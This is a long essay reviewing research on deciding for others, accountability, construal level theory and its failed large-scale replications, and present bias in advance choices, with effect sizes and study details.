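The choice of dilemmas limits the result more seriously. Stone and colleagues picked those with the clearest social values, and they acknowledge that they did not sample safety decisions systematically. In many real decisions, social values don't clearly favor one option. For example, a family deciding whether an elderly relative should have a risky operation may find that others would approve of either choice, in which case the theory predicts very little.

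Money is a similar case. Stone and Allgaier found that people place no particular value on taking risks with money, which fits the near-zero average in the financial studies. This finding does not explain why choices about gains and losses shifted in opposite directions. Social values could explain that only if people approved of gambling for gains and disapproved of gambling over losses. Weaker feelings explain the opposite shifts better.

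In the experiment, the friend also asked participants for a decision. Stone and colleagues point out that this may have put participants in the role of speaking for society, since a person who asks "should I ask her to dance?" often wants encouragement. A surrogate whom nobody has asked, such as a relative deciding for an unconscious patient, might behave differently.

*Self-Other Differences in Risky Decision Making*, a study from Wake Forest University, found more support for social values theory than for the idea that choosing for others makes people think more abstractly. Participants took more risk for others in a minor relationship dilemma, and neither an abstract mindset nor a more distant date changed how much risk they took.

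### Having to answer for the choice

Stone and colleagues suggest that people follow a norm, instead of working out what is best for the recipient, because it protects them from blame. A baseball manager who makes the standard move is blamed less when it fails, and the same may be true of a friend or a doctor. If so, surrogates would be expected to choose differently when somebody can hold them to account.

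Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann (2014), in *Risk taking by agents*, tested this with an investment task. The agents in the title are people, not machines. In each of five rounds, an investor divided 100 points, worth €1 in total, between a safe asset that returned the amount invested and a risky one. The risky asset had a one-in-three chance of paying a profit of 250 per cent and otherwise lost everything. Its average return was 16.7 per cent, so investing less in it reduced expected earnings.

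Pollmann and colleagues had 44 participants invest for themselves and another 100 invest for a partner, who received the whole result. Those investing for a partner were in three groups. In the first, the partner could not respond to the investor's decision. In the second, the partner saw the decision and could reward the investor with up to 100 points before anyone knew the outcome. In the third, the partner saw both the decision and the outcome before choosing a reward. The researchers separated these two kinds of reward because people tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was pure luck.

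In the first round, people investing for themselves put about 54 points into the risky asset, judging by the expected returns that Pollmann and colleagues report. People investing for a partner who could not reward them put in about 70. Investors put in about 50 when the partner could reward the decision, and about 57 when the partner could reward the outcome. So the extra risk for others disappeared once investors had to answer to them. The evidence is weaker for rewards based on the outcome, where the reduction was only marginally significant.

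By the fifth round, people investing for a partner who couldn't hold them accountable took about as much risk as people investing for themselves. Only investors whose partners judged the decision before the outcome was known remained more cautious. The extra risk people took for others may therefore have come from the unfamiliar task and the €1 stake, and a fund manager with ten years' experience may not take it.

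It is also unclear why accountability worked. Pollmann and colleagues think it may have narrowed the empathy gap by making investors consider what their partners would want. It is equally possible that investors wanted the reward and assumed that a modest investment was the safest way to earn it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the possibility of a reward gives investors a reason both to consider their partners' wishes and to invest modestly.

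Several other studies found that responsibility makes people more careful:

- In an experiment by Losecaat Vermeer that Batteux and colleagues describe, people took more risk with gains for someone else than for themselves, but the difference was smaller when they had more responsibility.
- Garcia-Retamero and Galesic found that doctors made more conservative choices for patients than for themselves, which Batteux and colleagues attribute to fear of legal consequences.
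- In *Experimental evidence on project choice and accountability*, people who might have to justify their decisions chose a riskier, more profitable project less often. A larger share of the profit partly offset this, and so did a recommendation from the person they were working for.

But accountability can also make people less cautious. Pahlke and colleagues found that expecting to explain their choices to the recipient in person made participants less risk-averse, though only for gambles that could bring either a gain or a loss. Pollmann and colleagues suggest that a strong fear of losses is hard to defend to someone else. Someone who turns down a good bet because the possible loss feels bad may struggle to give a better reason. Accountability probably encourages whatever choice the decision-maker expects to be able to justify, and this depends on the audience.

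A small change in wording may be enough to trigger such expectations. In an investment experiment earlier than the one already described, Eriksen and Kvaløy told participants that the recipient was "your client" and that their task was to manage the client's money. Those participants took less risk for others. Pollmann and colleagues used the neutral phrase "another participant" and found the opposite. They suspect that the wording explains the difference, but call this speculation.

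*Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* applies the blame explanation to gains and losses. It proposes that surrogates prefer sure gains, for which they can take credit, and avoid sure losses, for which they are plainly responsible. If so, they should take less risk for others than for themselves with gains and more with losses, the opposite of what the weaker-feelings explanation predicts. The average results for choices about money fit the weaker-feelings explanation better. But few of those studies varied whether surrogates had to answer for their choices, so blame could still matter more when recipients can complain.

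All of these explanations assume that the surrogate means well, or at least wants to appear to. *Antisocial motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience* questions that assumption. People might pick the better of two gambles for themselves and the worse one for somebody else. Whether this looks like caution or boldness depends only on which gamble is worse. In "decisions from experience", people learn about the gambles by trying them, and the finding may not carry over to decisions about a friend's health or love life. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every cautious choice is considerate.

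### When the decision-maker keeps the payoff

A principal who programs a machine agent and keeps the payoff has no recipient whose tastes they might misjudge, no one to whom they owe prudence or encouragement, and no client who can withhold a reward.

A principal who expects other people to see the instructions given to a machine might still want them to look respectable, since the students in Stone and colleagues' pretest rated how their group would view their *own* actions. But according to social values theory, such norms weigh more heavily in choices for others than in choices for oneself, and nothing in the theory suggests that the same is true of instructions to a machine.

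Feelings could still be weaker after the change, because this effect doesn't require another person. Loewenstein and colleagues list an outcome's vividness and the time until it occurs among the factors that determine how strongly people feel about a risk. The principal may therefore feel little about an offer they can only imagine.

If anger makes people refuse unfair offers, calmer principals should accept more of them, but de Melo and colleagues found the opposite.

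## Whether distance makes thinking more abstract

De Melo and colleagues suspect that people refused more offers through an agent because programming it made them think more abstractly. That explanation relies on construal level theory, so it holds only if distance makes people think more abstractly. Early experiments suggested a large effect, but when 78 laboratories tested the claim together, they found very little effect.

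### From distance to abstraction to choice

Construal level theory claims that distance makes thinking more abstract, and that abstraction in turn affects choice. Studies of the second step usually concern desirability, which is how good an outcome would be, and feasibility, which is how easy it would be to get. Suppose someone is choosing between two evening classes, one with an excellent teacher across town and one with a mediocre teacher next door. The theory treats the quality of the class as the general feature and the journey as a detail. It therefore predicts that the excellent class will appeal more, relative to the convenient one, if the course starts next year than if it starts tomorrow.

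*The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments with this pattern. Todorov, Goren and Trope (2007) asked people whether they would sign up for promotional campaigns that were either very likely or very unlikely to go ahead. When the campaigns were unlikely, people were keener on the desirable ones and less keen on the merely feasible ones. Liviatan, Trope and Liberman (2008) had students judge short stories by writers who supposedly took either the same courses as they did or different ones. When the writer took different courses, students gave more weight to the quality of the writing and less to an irrelevant skill the writer had.

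These results fit the chain, but they don't test its first link, because something other than abstraction could have changed the judgements. With delays, for example, present bias (the extra pull of immediate rewards) could make people accept more inconvenience if it comes next year than if it comes tomorrow. Researchers who extend the theory to moral judgement at a distance face the same problem. Any test of the first link needs to measure how abstractly people are thinking.

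According to the theory, distance should have this effect because general features change less over distance than details do. Soderberg and colleagues give the example that a request to "play a CD" only makes sense where people have CDs, while a request to "play some music" works in far more times and places. Someone planning for next year, or for a person they hardly know, can't be sure of the details, so it helps to think in terms that will probably still apply.

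This argument is sensible for time, space and other people, but less convincing for likelihood. If a friend might move house on Saturday, the boxes and the stairs are the same whether the chance is 95 per cent or 5 per cent. Thinking about the stairs may be a waste of effort if the move probably won't happen, but that has nothing to do with details changing. Still, the theory makes the same prediction for all four kinds of distance.

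### Locking a door

The most common way of measuring construal level is the Behavior Identification Form, which Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday actions and gives two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". The first describes how a person does it, and the second, which is more abstract, describes why. A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they pick.

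Vallacher and Wegner designed the form to measure lasting differences between people. Researchers on construal level theory use it to look for temporary changes, by asking one group to imagine the actions close by and another to imagine them at a distance.

Liberman and Trope did this in 1998 with 32 participants and 19 of the actions. Some participants imagined doing the actions "tomorrow" and the others "next year". Calderon and colleagues calculate from the published statistics that the next-year group scored 0.92 standard deviations higher. If that were the true difference, a typical person in the next-year group would give more abstract answers than about 82 per cent of the tomorrow group. But with so few participants, the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.18 to 1.66, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight effect to a very large one.

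Fujita and colleagues (2006) tested distance in space. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine that they had moved to a new apartment, either less than 3 miles away or over 3,000 miles away near Los Angeles. The students then chose descriptions for 13 actions they might do there. Those who imagined the distant apartment chose more abstract descriptions, with an effect of 0.55 and an interval from 0.06 to 1.03.

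Other experiments found similar effects without the form. In one that Soderberg and colleagues describe, New York University students wrote about a video they had watched, and used more abstract language if they thought the video came from the university's campus in Florence rather than the one in Manhattan. In another, by Wakslak and colleagues, people tried to recognise objects in fragmented pictures, which requires seeing the whole instead of the pieces. They did the practice items more abstractly if they had a 5 per cent chance of having to take the full test later than if they had a 95 per cent chance.

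The results from the form alone were less consistent than the two best-known experiments suggest. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood's *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* (2021) lists eight results from other laboratories. Liberman and Trope, Fujita and colleagues, and two other teams, each with at most 68 participants, found effects between 0.54 and 0.88, on a scale that corrects slightly for small samples. A study of 150 people found 0.34. Another team found 0.32 for the future but −0.31 for the past. By far the largest study, an unpublished one that Bar-Anan ran in 2009 with 897 participants, found an effect in the opposite direction (−0.18), and its interval excluded zero.

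The unweighted average of the eight results is 0.39. Weighting each result by its precision brings the average to almost exactly zero, because Bar-Anan's study gets about two-thirds of the weight. Neither figure is a good estimate of the true effect, but the gap between them shows how much the case for the theory depended on very small experiments.

### What the published experiments add up to

Soderberg and colleagues combined 310 effect sizes from 125 studies that measured abstraction directly and found an average effect of g = 0.475 (interval 0.405 to 0.545). This is close to the average effect in social psychology (0.43). The effect did not differ reliably among the four kinds of distance, as the theory predicts.

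They also looked for warning signs, such as an effect that only the theory's founders can find. Researchers from the laboratories of the founders, Trope and Liberman, reported slightly smaller effects (0.469) than independent researchers did (0.482), and the effects did not shrink over the years. However, the effects were much smaller in online studies, and they were larger when the distance was imaginary (0.55) than when the researchers presented it as real (0.35). The difference between imaginary and real distance matters for the theory's practical use, because a person who chooses for a client or plans for next month faces a real distance.

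The bigger problem was publication bias. If journals mostly publish studies that find an effect, their average effect will be too high. Soderberg and colleagues saw signs of this, as small studies with small effects seemed to be missing. They applied a correction called trim and fill, which adds imaginary studies until the results spread symmetrically around the average. It added 39 studies and reduced the estimate to 0.299.

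They did not adopt the lower figure, partly because real differences between studies can also make the results look lopsided. They also argued that unreliable measures make effects look too small, which would partly offset the publication bias. This is true, but they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the two errors are similar in size. They calculated that it would take 15,202 missing studies with no effect on average to make the overall result non-significant. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the calculation assumes the published results are accurate. Researchers can inflate an effect without hiding any studies if they try several analyses and report only the one that worked.

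*Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, a 2022 post by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack on the blog Replication Index, examined 3,970 test results from 200 articles on construal level. Schimmack estimated from the strength of the evidence that only about 14 per cent of all the tests researchers had run would have been significant. A separate analysis of Trope's articles also gave an estimate of 14 per cent, although 74 per cent of the published tests were significant. The analysis of the 200 articles is crude because it included every test, even those unrelated to the theory. A group of researchers was planning a large replication, and Schimmack predicted that it would find an effect below 0.2.

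In 2024 Maier and colleagues reanalyzed Soderberg and colleagues' data with a newer correction for bias. According to Calderon and colleagues, the corrected estimate of distance's effect on construal level was close to zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results than studies with so little statistical power should have produced.

Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* that no single correction works best in all conditions, so when corrections disagree, researchers can pick the one they like. The new method addresses this by averaging across several corrections. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the method can pull an estimate towards zero twice, once through its starting assumptions about how large effects are and again through the weight it gives to the possibility of no effect.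 The same blog had bluntly dismissed construal level theory, so this objection is unlikely to come from a wish to defend the theory.

Reasonable corrections to the same studies therefore put the effect anywhere from about zero to 0.3. Researchers also disagreed about which studies belonged in the average. Calderon and colleagues screened 134 experiments from the meta-analysis and judged that 47 had not measured construal level directly. In some, for instance, people rated desirability and feasibility, which is closer to the second link of the chain than the first.

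Sánchez and colleagues thought the next step was to collect new data. They included Ledgerwood, who had worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, and they now thought its estimate was probably too high. They preregistered a laboratory test of distance in time alone, with 520 students at a university in California. The students selected the date that was one day or one year away, spent a full minute imagining their lives then, and filled in the whole form with that time in mind.

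The researchers excluded students who had entered the wrong date, misremembered the time frame or met another exclusion criterion, which left 485. Students imagining next year chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.60 for those imagining tomorrow. The effect size was 0.276, with an interval from 0.097 to 0.455. For locking a door, 65 per cent chose "securing the house" for tomorrow and 70 per cent for next year. "Reading" changed most, with 63 per cent choosing "gaining knowledge" for tomorrow and 79 per cent for next year. A few actions showed the opposite effect. For example, students were less likely to describe picking an apple as getting something to eat when they imagined doing it next year.

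This is the best evidence for the theory's first link, at least for time, but the effect is less than a third as large as the one Liberman and Trope found with 32 people.

### Seventy-eight laboratories

Calderon and colleagues published a much larger test in April 2026. It was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before anyone collected data. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions obtained usable answers from 11,775 people. Most were students, the average age was about 22, and 69 per cent were women.

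Calderon and colleagues tested five measures of construal level by explicitly telling people to think concretely or abstractly. Only the Behavior Identification Form worked as intended on a computer, showing a strong effect of 1.42, so they used it throughout.

Each participant joined one of four experiments, and within it imagined the actions as either close or distant:

- **Time.** This repeated the study by Liberman and Trope, with the same 19 actions taking place tomorrow or next year.
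- **Space.** This repeated the study by Fujita and colleagues. Each laboratory used its own city and a distant one in the same country, so participants in Gothenburg imagined a new home just outside the city or one over 1,200 km away near Kiruna. The researchers worked from the original materials, which turned out to differ from the description in the 2006 article.
- **Likelihood.** There was no suitable study to repeat, so the researchers adapted earlier methods. Participants imagined helping a friend who would move house only if a job application succeeded, and the friend put the chance at 95 or 5 per cent.
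- **Social distance.** This was also a new combination of earlier methods. Participants imagined somebody else doing the actions. A British woman of 24 might read about Hannah, who was 26 and shared her interests and educational background, or about Paul, who was 44 and had little in common with her.

If the theory is right, the distant group should choose more abstract descriptions in all four. The results were:

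| Distance | Abstract choices, close | Abstract choices, distant | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.09 of 19 | 9.41 of 19 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 8.31 of 13 | 8.41 of 13 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Likelihood | 4.53 of 9 | 4.62 of 9 | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Social | 10.60 of 25 | 9.28 of 25 | −0.27 | −0.35 to −0.19 |

Only time had a detectable effect in the predicted direction, and it was 9 per cent of the size that Liberman and Trope had found. On average, participants chose about 0.3 more abstract descriptions out of 19 when an action was set next year rather than tomorrow. Space and likelihood made no detectable difference. Social distance had a clear effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted: participants described the actions of Hannah, the socially closer person, more abstractly than Paul's.

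### Why Hannah shows friendliness and Paul says hello

A simple explanation for the social result is that the abstract descriptions of most actions on the form also sound nicer. Greeting someone can be "saying hello" or "showing friendliness", and resisting temptation can be "saying 'no'" or "showing moral courage". People who want to speak well of someone like themselves will therefore choose the abstract descriptions, whether or not they are thinking abstractly.

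A reviewer had raised this possibility before the data came in. Calderon and colleagues asked 300 people to rate how positive each description was and another 302 to compare the two descriptions of each action. Both groups judged the abstract descriptions clearly more positive (by 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations). The researchers then checked an earlier experiment on social distance and went ahead because the problem didn't seem to have affected its result.

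In the new data, the more flattering the abstract description was, the more people preferred it for the similar person over the dissimilar one. When Calderon and colleagues estimated the effect for an action whose two descriptions were equally pleasant, it shrank from −0.27 to 0.006. The experiment therefore gives no evidence for or against the direction the theory predicts.

The same adjustment slightly increased the effect for time in the theory's favour, from 0.08 to 0.12 (interval 0.06 to 0.19). It barely changed the effects for space and likelihood, which were both 0.03 afterwards. The temporal effect also varied by action. Five of the 19 actions showed a reliable shift towards the abstract description and five showed a reliable shift away from it, which fits somewhat poorly with a theory about a general change in how people think.

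The social result is the most relevant of the four to choosing for others. People did not think more abstractly about a dissimilar stranger than about somebody like themselves. But the participants only described the other person's actions and did not decide anything for them. The experiment also did not compare self with other, because nobody thought about their own actions.

Earlier researchers probably found much larger effects because their samples were too small. The median earlier experiment had 70 participants, whereas detecting an effect of 0.08 four times out of five takes about 4,900. With 70 people in two equal groups, a difference is statistically significant only if it is about 0.48 or more. If the true effect is 0.08, any significant result in the right direction from a study of that size overstates it at least sixfold. A literature made up largely of such results could easily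 produce an average like the 0.475 that Soderberg and colleagues found.

A second project suggests that the problem extends beyond a single questionnaire. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, a 2025 talk at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, described attempts to replicate 20 published studies, chosen at random from those that met the researchers' criteria. The replications used 6,513 participants in total, two and a half times as many as the original studies. Nineteen of the 20 studies failed to replicate, and the average effect was a correlation below 0.10 (a *d* below about 0.2).

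### The case against the replication

In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a 2026 commentary in the same journal, defenders of the theory argue that the multi-lab project fell short of the usual standards of psychological research. They write that many participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the language they were answering in, some translations lost the intended meaning, and the manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with how positive the answers sounded. They also report a reanalysis of some of the data and a new replication study, both of which found that temporal distance made people think more abstractly.

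The complaint about inattention has some basis. When Calderon and colleagues asked participants what they had been told to imagine, 17 per cent chose the wrong answer, and 21.5 per cent did so in the time experiment. Only 12 of the 520 students in Sánchez and colleagues' study, about 2 per cent, made the equivalent mistake. The multi-lab check was harder because it included tempting wrong answers such as "18 months from now", but the gap is large.

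Even so, inattention can't explain much of the difference in results. Removing everyone who failed the check left the temporal effect at 0.08, although the interval then just included zero. A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Suppose the true effect on attentive people is 0.276, as Sánchez and colleagues found, and inattentive people show no effect. About 71 per cent of participants would have to have ignored the instructions to dilute the effect to 0.08, or 91 per cent if the true effect were the original 0.92.

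The objection about translation is harder to assess. Calderon and colleagues had independent translators check each version by translating it back into English, and they found no sign that the effects varied by country or language. If poor translation were hiding a substantial effect, that effect should have appeared in the laboratories that used English. But each laboratory had only about 37 people in each experiment, so its estimate was very imprecise, and comparisons between laboratories could have missed modest differences. Calderon and colleagues give a range of −0.13 to 0.29 for the temporal effect in a new laboratory, which just includes an effect as large as the one in California.

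The two sides mean partly different things when they discuss the strength of the manipulations. Calderon and colleagues asked people to rate how distant each situation felt, and the differences were large, from 0.98 for time to 1.98 for likelihood. But these participants were rating the wording from an experiment they had not taken part in, so that memory and their own earlier answers would not influence them. The commentary's objection that such a check does not test the manipulation itself is fair, because someone can agree that next year feels further away than tomorrow without feeling any distance while imagining brushing their teeth next year.

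This could also explain why Sánchez and colleagues found a larger effect. Their students worked out the date and spent a minute picturing their lives on it, whereas the multi-lab participants went more or less straight to the form. But Calderon and colleagues closely followed Liberman and Trope's materials, so if one manipulation was weak, the other was too. A weak manipulation therefore can't explain why Liberman and Trope found an effect of 0.92 in 32 people while Calderon and colleagues found no noticeable effect in nearly 3,000.

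Calderon and colleagues also found a temporal effect, so the commentary's new temporal result matters less than it might appear to. The disagreement about time is mainly over the size of the effect, and the results are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. The intervals from the multi-lab study and from Sánchez and colleagues overlap between about 0.10 and 0.16 standard deviations, and the multi-lab estimate that allows for positive wording, 0.12, falls within that range. The evidence for the other three distances is weaker, since neither the commentary's reanalysis nor its new study is reported as finding an effect for them.

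*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary, also raises questions about design and measurement, but it focuses less on whether the theory has succeeded or failed than on how researchers revise theories as evidence accumulates. It recommends sharing data and materials in forms that are easy to find and reuse. That would help, but construal level theory also needs to become more specific. Calderon and colleagues argue that such a broad and influential theory should specify the conditions in which its effects reliably appear. At present it doesn't specify how much distance is needed, or which measures of abstraction should change with distance.

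### How much abstraction could change a choice

Even a small effect of distance on thinking might matter if thinking strongly affects choice. Multiplying the two effects gives an estimate of how much distance could change choices by changing how people think.

If each standard deviation of extra abstraction shifts choices by half a standard deviation, the temporal effect of 0.08 would shift them by 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 standard deviations. The 0.5 is an assumption, and quite a generous one. If half of a group would refuse an unfair offer tomorrow, a shift of this size would mean that between 51 and 52 per cent would refuse it next year. An experiment would need nearly 20,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

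Other estimates of the first link give larger answers:

| Source of the first link | Distance to abstraction | Distance to choice, through abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues, time | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Upper end of their interval | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Sánchez and colleagues, time | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Soderberg and colleagues, all distances | 0.475 | 0.24 |

Only the last of these estimates is close to the self-other difference that Batteux and colleagues found for medical decisions, and it is the one most vulnerable to publication bias. None is close to the difference for relationship decisions. Abstraction might contribute a little to such differences, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

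The calculation assumes that the Behavior Identification Form measures the kind of abstraction that affects choices. If the form is noisy, it will understate the first link. But even if only half of the variation in scores reflected real differences in construal level, the true temporal effect would be about 0.11 instead of 0.08, and the final figure would still be small, at just under 0.06.

A more serious possibility is that the form measures the wrong thing. It covers why and how people do things, but in the theory, abstract thinking also includes thinking in broad categories and thinking about causes instead of effects. Distance could affect those more. Calderon and colleagues cite research by Nguyen and colleagues (2023) suggesting that a modified version of the form may show larger and more reliable effects of time. They also point out that scores on the existing form changed a lot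 when people were told to think abstractly. Distance in time changed the scores only about one-eighteenth as much. That comparison is a little unfair to the theory, though, because people just told to think about purposes will pick descriptions that mention them.

The calculation also depends on how strongly a study manipulated distance. A gap of ten years, or a real decision, might have more effect than imagining household chores next year. The evidence is mixed. Soderberg and colleagues found larger effects in studies where the near and distant dates were further apart. But in the multi-lab study, labs whose participants felt a greater difference in distance did not find larger effects on abstraction.

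Finally, the figure of 0.04 covers only the change that passes through abstraction. Distance could affect choices much more in other ways, and Soderberg and colleagues did find a medium-sized effect on judgements and behaviour as well as on abstraction. Calderon and colleagues ask how such a tiny change in thinking could have such large consequences. Publication bias may have inflated the reported consequences too, as the 19 failed replications suggest. Or the consequences may be real but have a different cause, such as weaker feelings about distant events. A change in what people choose at a distance is therefore poor evidence that they were thinking more abstractly, unless the experimenters also measured abstraction.

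## Why choices made in advance favour what people think they should do

Someone who chooses next Friday's dinner today may pick the salad, then order the pizza when Friday comes. According to construal level theory, such reversals happen because people think more abstractly about distant choices. In advance they think about their health, but at the table they think about whether a salad will leave them hungry. But present bias, the extra pull of immediate rewards, can cause the same reversal in someone who thinks equally abstractly on both days.

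### How timing alone can reverse a choice

A common version of present bias is a formula for the value, U, that a person puts on an option:

U = u(0) + β Σ δ^t u(t)

Here u(0) is the pleasure or pain the option brings immediately, and u(t) is what it brings t periods later. The sum covers all the later periods. The factor δ represents ordinary impatience, which reduces the value by the same proportion for each further period of waiting. The factor β is a single extra reduction for everything that isn't immediate. Someone with a β of 1 has no present bias.

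Suppose an evening on the sofa brings comfort worth 6 at the time, and an evening at the gym brings a benefit worth 10 later. To keep the sums simple, let β be 0.5 and δ be 1.

- On the evening itself, the comfort is worth 6 and the benefit is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so comfort wins.
- A week in advance, both lie in the future. The comfort is worth 3 and the benefit 5, so the benefit wins.

In the advance decision, β reduces both sides equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. On the evening itself, the person chooses the gym only if β is above 0.6. A β of 0.5 is a strong bias, though perhaps not an absurd one. *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) cites a calibration from Americans' retirement wealth in which a dollar a year away is worth about 53 cents today.

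Present bias affects a choice only if some of its consequences are immediate. In an ultimatum game for lottery tickets, the draw comes later whether the responder answers on the spot or fills in a form beforehand. The only immediate reward is the satisfaction of refusing a mean offer, which a person filling in a form doesn't have yet. Present bias therefore predicts fewer refusals in advance, but de Melo and colleagues found more refusals through agents.

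Early tests used money. In one that Milkman and colleagues describe, most people preferred a hypothetical $50 now to $100 in six months, but preferred $100 in 18 months to $50 in 12. Both choices offered an extra $50 for waiting six more months. However, people may have doubted that an experimenter would still pay after six months, and money is a poor stand-in for pleasure because nobody has to spend it on the day it arrives. Researchers therefore turned to things that people watch, eat or have to put up with.

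### Wants and shoulds

When one option brings more pleasure in the moment and another brings more in total afterwards, Milkman and colleagues call the first a "want" and the second a "should". Either can be the better choice. If the evening on the sofa were worth 12, staying in would be the right choice, but the gym would still be the should.

In a 1999 experiment by Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, people picked three films from a list of 14 highbrow and 10 lowbrow ones. Those who chose each film on the day they would watch it picked more lowbrow films than those who chose all three beforehand. Milkman and colleagues found a similar pattern in four months of records from an Australian DVD rental company. Customers kept films like documentaries longer than action films, presumably because they put off watching the documentaries until they were in a more serious mood.

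The people who chose their films beforehand also chose them all at once, which could have affected their choices separately from the delay. In a 1992 experiment on a dispute with a neighbour, people rated two settlements. One paid both sides the same, and the other paid both sides more but gave the neighbour the larger share. Participants who rated the settlements one at a time preferred the equal one, while those who saw them side by side preferred the one that paid them more.

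Milkman and colleagues class the larger but unequal settlement as the "should" choice, because the irritation of getting less than a neighbour passes and the money remains. By the same reasoning, a responder should accept 3 lottery tickets out of 20, and a form that lists every possible offer ought to encourage acceptance. But many people would say that they should refuse, so the scheme makes no clear prediction about unfair offers until somebody asks the participants which answer they think they should give.

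In *Future lock-in*, Rogers and Bazerman (2008) chose five policies that people felt they should support but did not want to: saving more, giving more to charity, raising petrol prices to reduce pollution, limiting fishing (which makes fish more expensive), and moving the participant's employer to a more profitable but less appealing region. Some participants read that a policy would start as soon as possible, and others that it would start in the distant future (for example, in two years, according to Overcoming Bias' *Beware Commitment*). Participants supported the policies more strongly when they would start in the distant future. The four experiments had more than 900 participants, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Help People Do the Right Thing*.

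Present bias does not explain this well. Even a petrol tax that starts "as soon as possible" is still some way off, so β should reduce the costs of both versions. A simpler possibility is that the delayed tax really would cost its supporters less, because they may have replaced their cars by then. People also expect to have more spare time and money, which psychologists call resource slack, in the future than they have now.

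Neither of these possibilities explains why Rogers and Bazerman found the same shift when they left the policy unchanged and varied only whether people were thinking about the near or the distant future. They also found that people associated the distant petrol tax more with reducing pollution and less with paying more for petrol, and that this partly accounted for the extra support. This second finding is weaker evidence, because people who already like a tax may be more likely to describe it by its purpose. But the researchers measured how people saw the policy they were judging, and distance could change that much more than it changed answers on the Behavior Identification Form.

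### A million grocery orders

These shifts can be small outside the laboratory. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2010), in *I’ll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, analysed more than a million orders from a North American online grocer whose customers had chosen delivery between one and five days ahead. To sort the goods, 154 people rated categories such as frozen vegetables and cookies as wants and as shoulds.

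For orders placed two to five days ahead, each extra day raised the share of spending on fresh food by 0.24 percentage points and lowered the share on treats by 0.04 points. For an average order of about $155, ordering five days ahead instead of two was associated with roughly $1.10 more spending on fresh food and 20 cents less on treats.

Even these small differences may not come from the delay. Milkman and colleagues compared each customer's orders with that customer's other orders, so they were not just comparing organised people with disorganised ones. But a customer who orders five days ahead may be having a calmer week, and may eat better in calm weeks anyway. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

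The pattern also broke down for the shortest delay, because orders for the next day contained about the same mix as orders for the day after. The β formula has no trouble with that, since both deliveries lie in the future, but then it can't explain the change between two days and five. Psychologists often use a smoother curve instead:

v = a / (1 + *k*d)

Here *v* is the present value of an amount *a* that arrives after a delay *d*, and *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 0.01 per day, $1,000 in 100 days is worth 1,000 / (1 + 1) = $500 today. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so it can explain changes between two future dates. But it predicts the largest change at the shortest delays, where the grocery data show none.

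To find out why, Milkman and colleagues surveyed 230 people. Those who imagined a delivery tomorrow listed more food for specific meals and less for stocking the cupboard. People also said that food for specific meals was more often food they should eat. If that is right, thinking concretely about Tuesday's dinner leads people to buy vegetables, whereas construal level theory usually predicts that abstract thinking favours what people think they should do.

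People deciding in advance can also favour indulgence. In a study by Kivetz and Simonson, 28 per cent of people waiting in an airport said they would choose a $50 bottle of wine over $55 in cash as a prize. They may have suspected they would never spend the cash on anything enjoyable.

How an organisation offers the advance choice also matters. In *Save More Today or Tomorrow*, Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment on retirement saving with 5,196 people. Offering people the options to save more now or later at the same time reduced their saving. In a separate survey, about three-quarters of industry professionals had expected such an offer to increase it. Follow-up experiments suggested that people took the choice of dates as a sign that saving wasn't urgent.

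### Future selves and other people

If people treat their own future selves a little like strangers, delay and social distance could have the same effect for the same reason. Pronin, Olivola and Kennedy (2008) tested this with four decisions: how much of a disgusting liquid to drink for science, how long to tutor other students during exams, how many emails to receive for charity, and whether to put off a lottery prize to get a larger one. People made similar decisions for their future selves and for others, and different ones for themselves in the present.

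According to Nautilus' *Why We Procrastinate*, students who expected to drink a mixture of ketchup and soy sauce that same day agreed to two tablespoons. Students committing themselves for the following semester, or committing other students, agreed to an average of half a cup, about four times as much.

In Doist's *Present Bias*, students offered 27 minutes of tutoring during the current exams and 85 minutes during the next ones. Offers made on behalf of new students did not differ reliably from the 85 minutes. Another group, told that they would probably be under the same pressure next time, offered 45 minutes. The reminder removed 40 of the 58 extra minutes, and β alone can't explain this because the dates hadn't changed. Most of the extra generosity seems to have come from forgetting how busy the next exams would be.

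Selfishness could also explain choices made for other people. A student who volunteers somebody else for half a cup of ketchup and soy sauce doesn't have to drink it. The lottery decision avoids this problem, because the chooser gains nothing by making another person wait for a larger prize. Even there, *Delaying rewards has greater effect on altruism* reports that people were more impulsive when the immediate prize was their own. Pronin and colleagues suggest that feelings have a special influence on decisions about the present self. This resembles the weaker-feelings explanation for risky choices on behalf of others.

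Direct replications of the four tasks are hard to find, and later researchers have mostly tested the underlying idea in other ways. Burum (2014), in *Do Yourself a Favor*, asked people how much money it would take for them to wait for a payment, and how much another person would have to receive before they gave up $5. The two answers were weakly correlated (about 0.2 among 97 people). In later experiments, people who expected to switch to another group left more than twice as much unpleasant work to their future selves.

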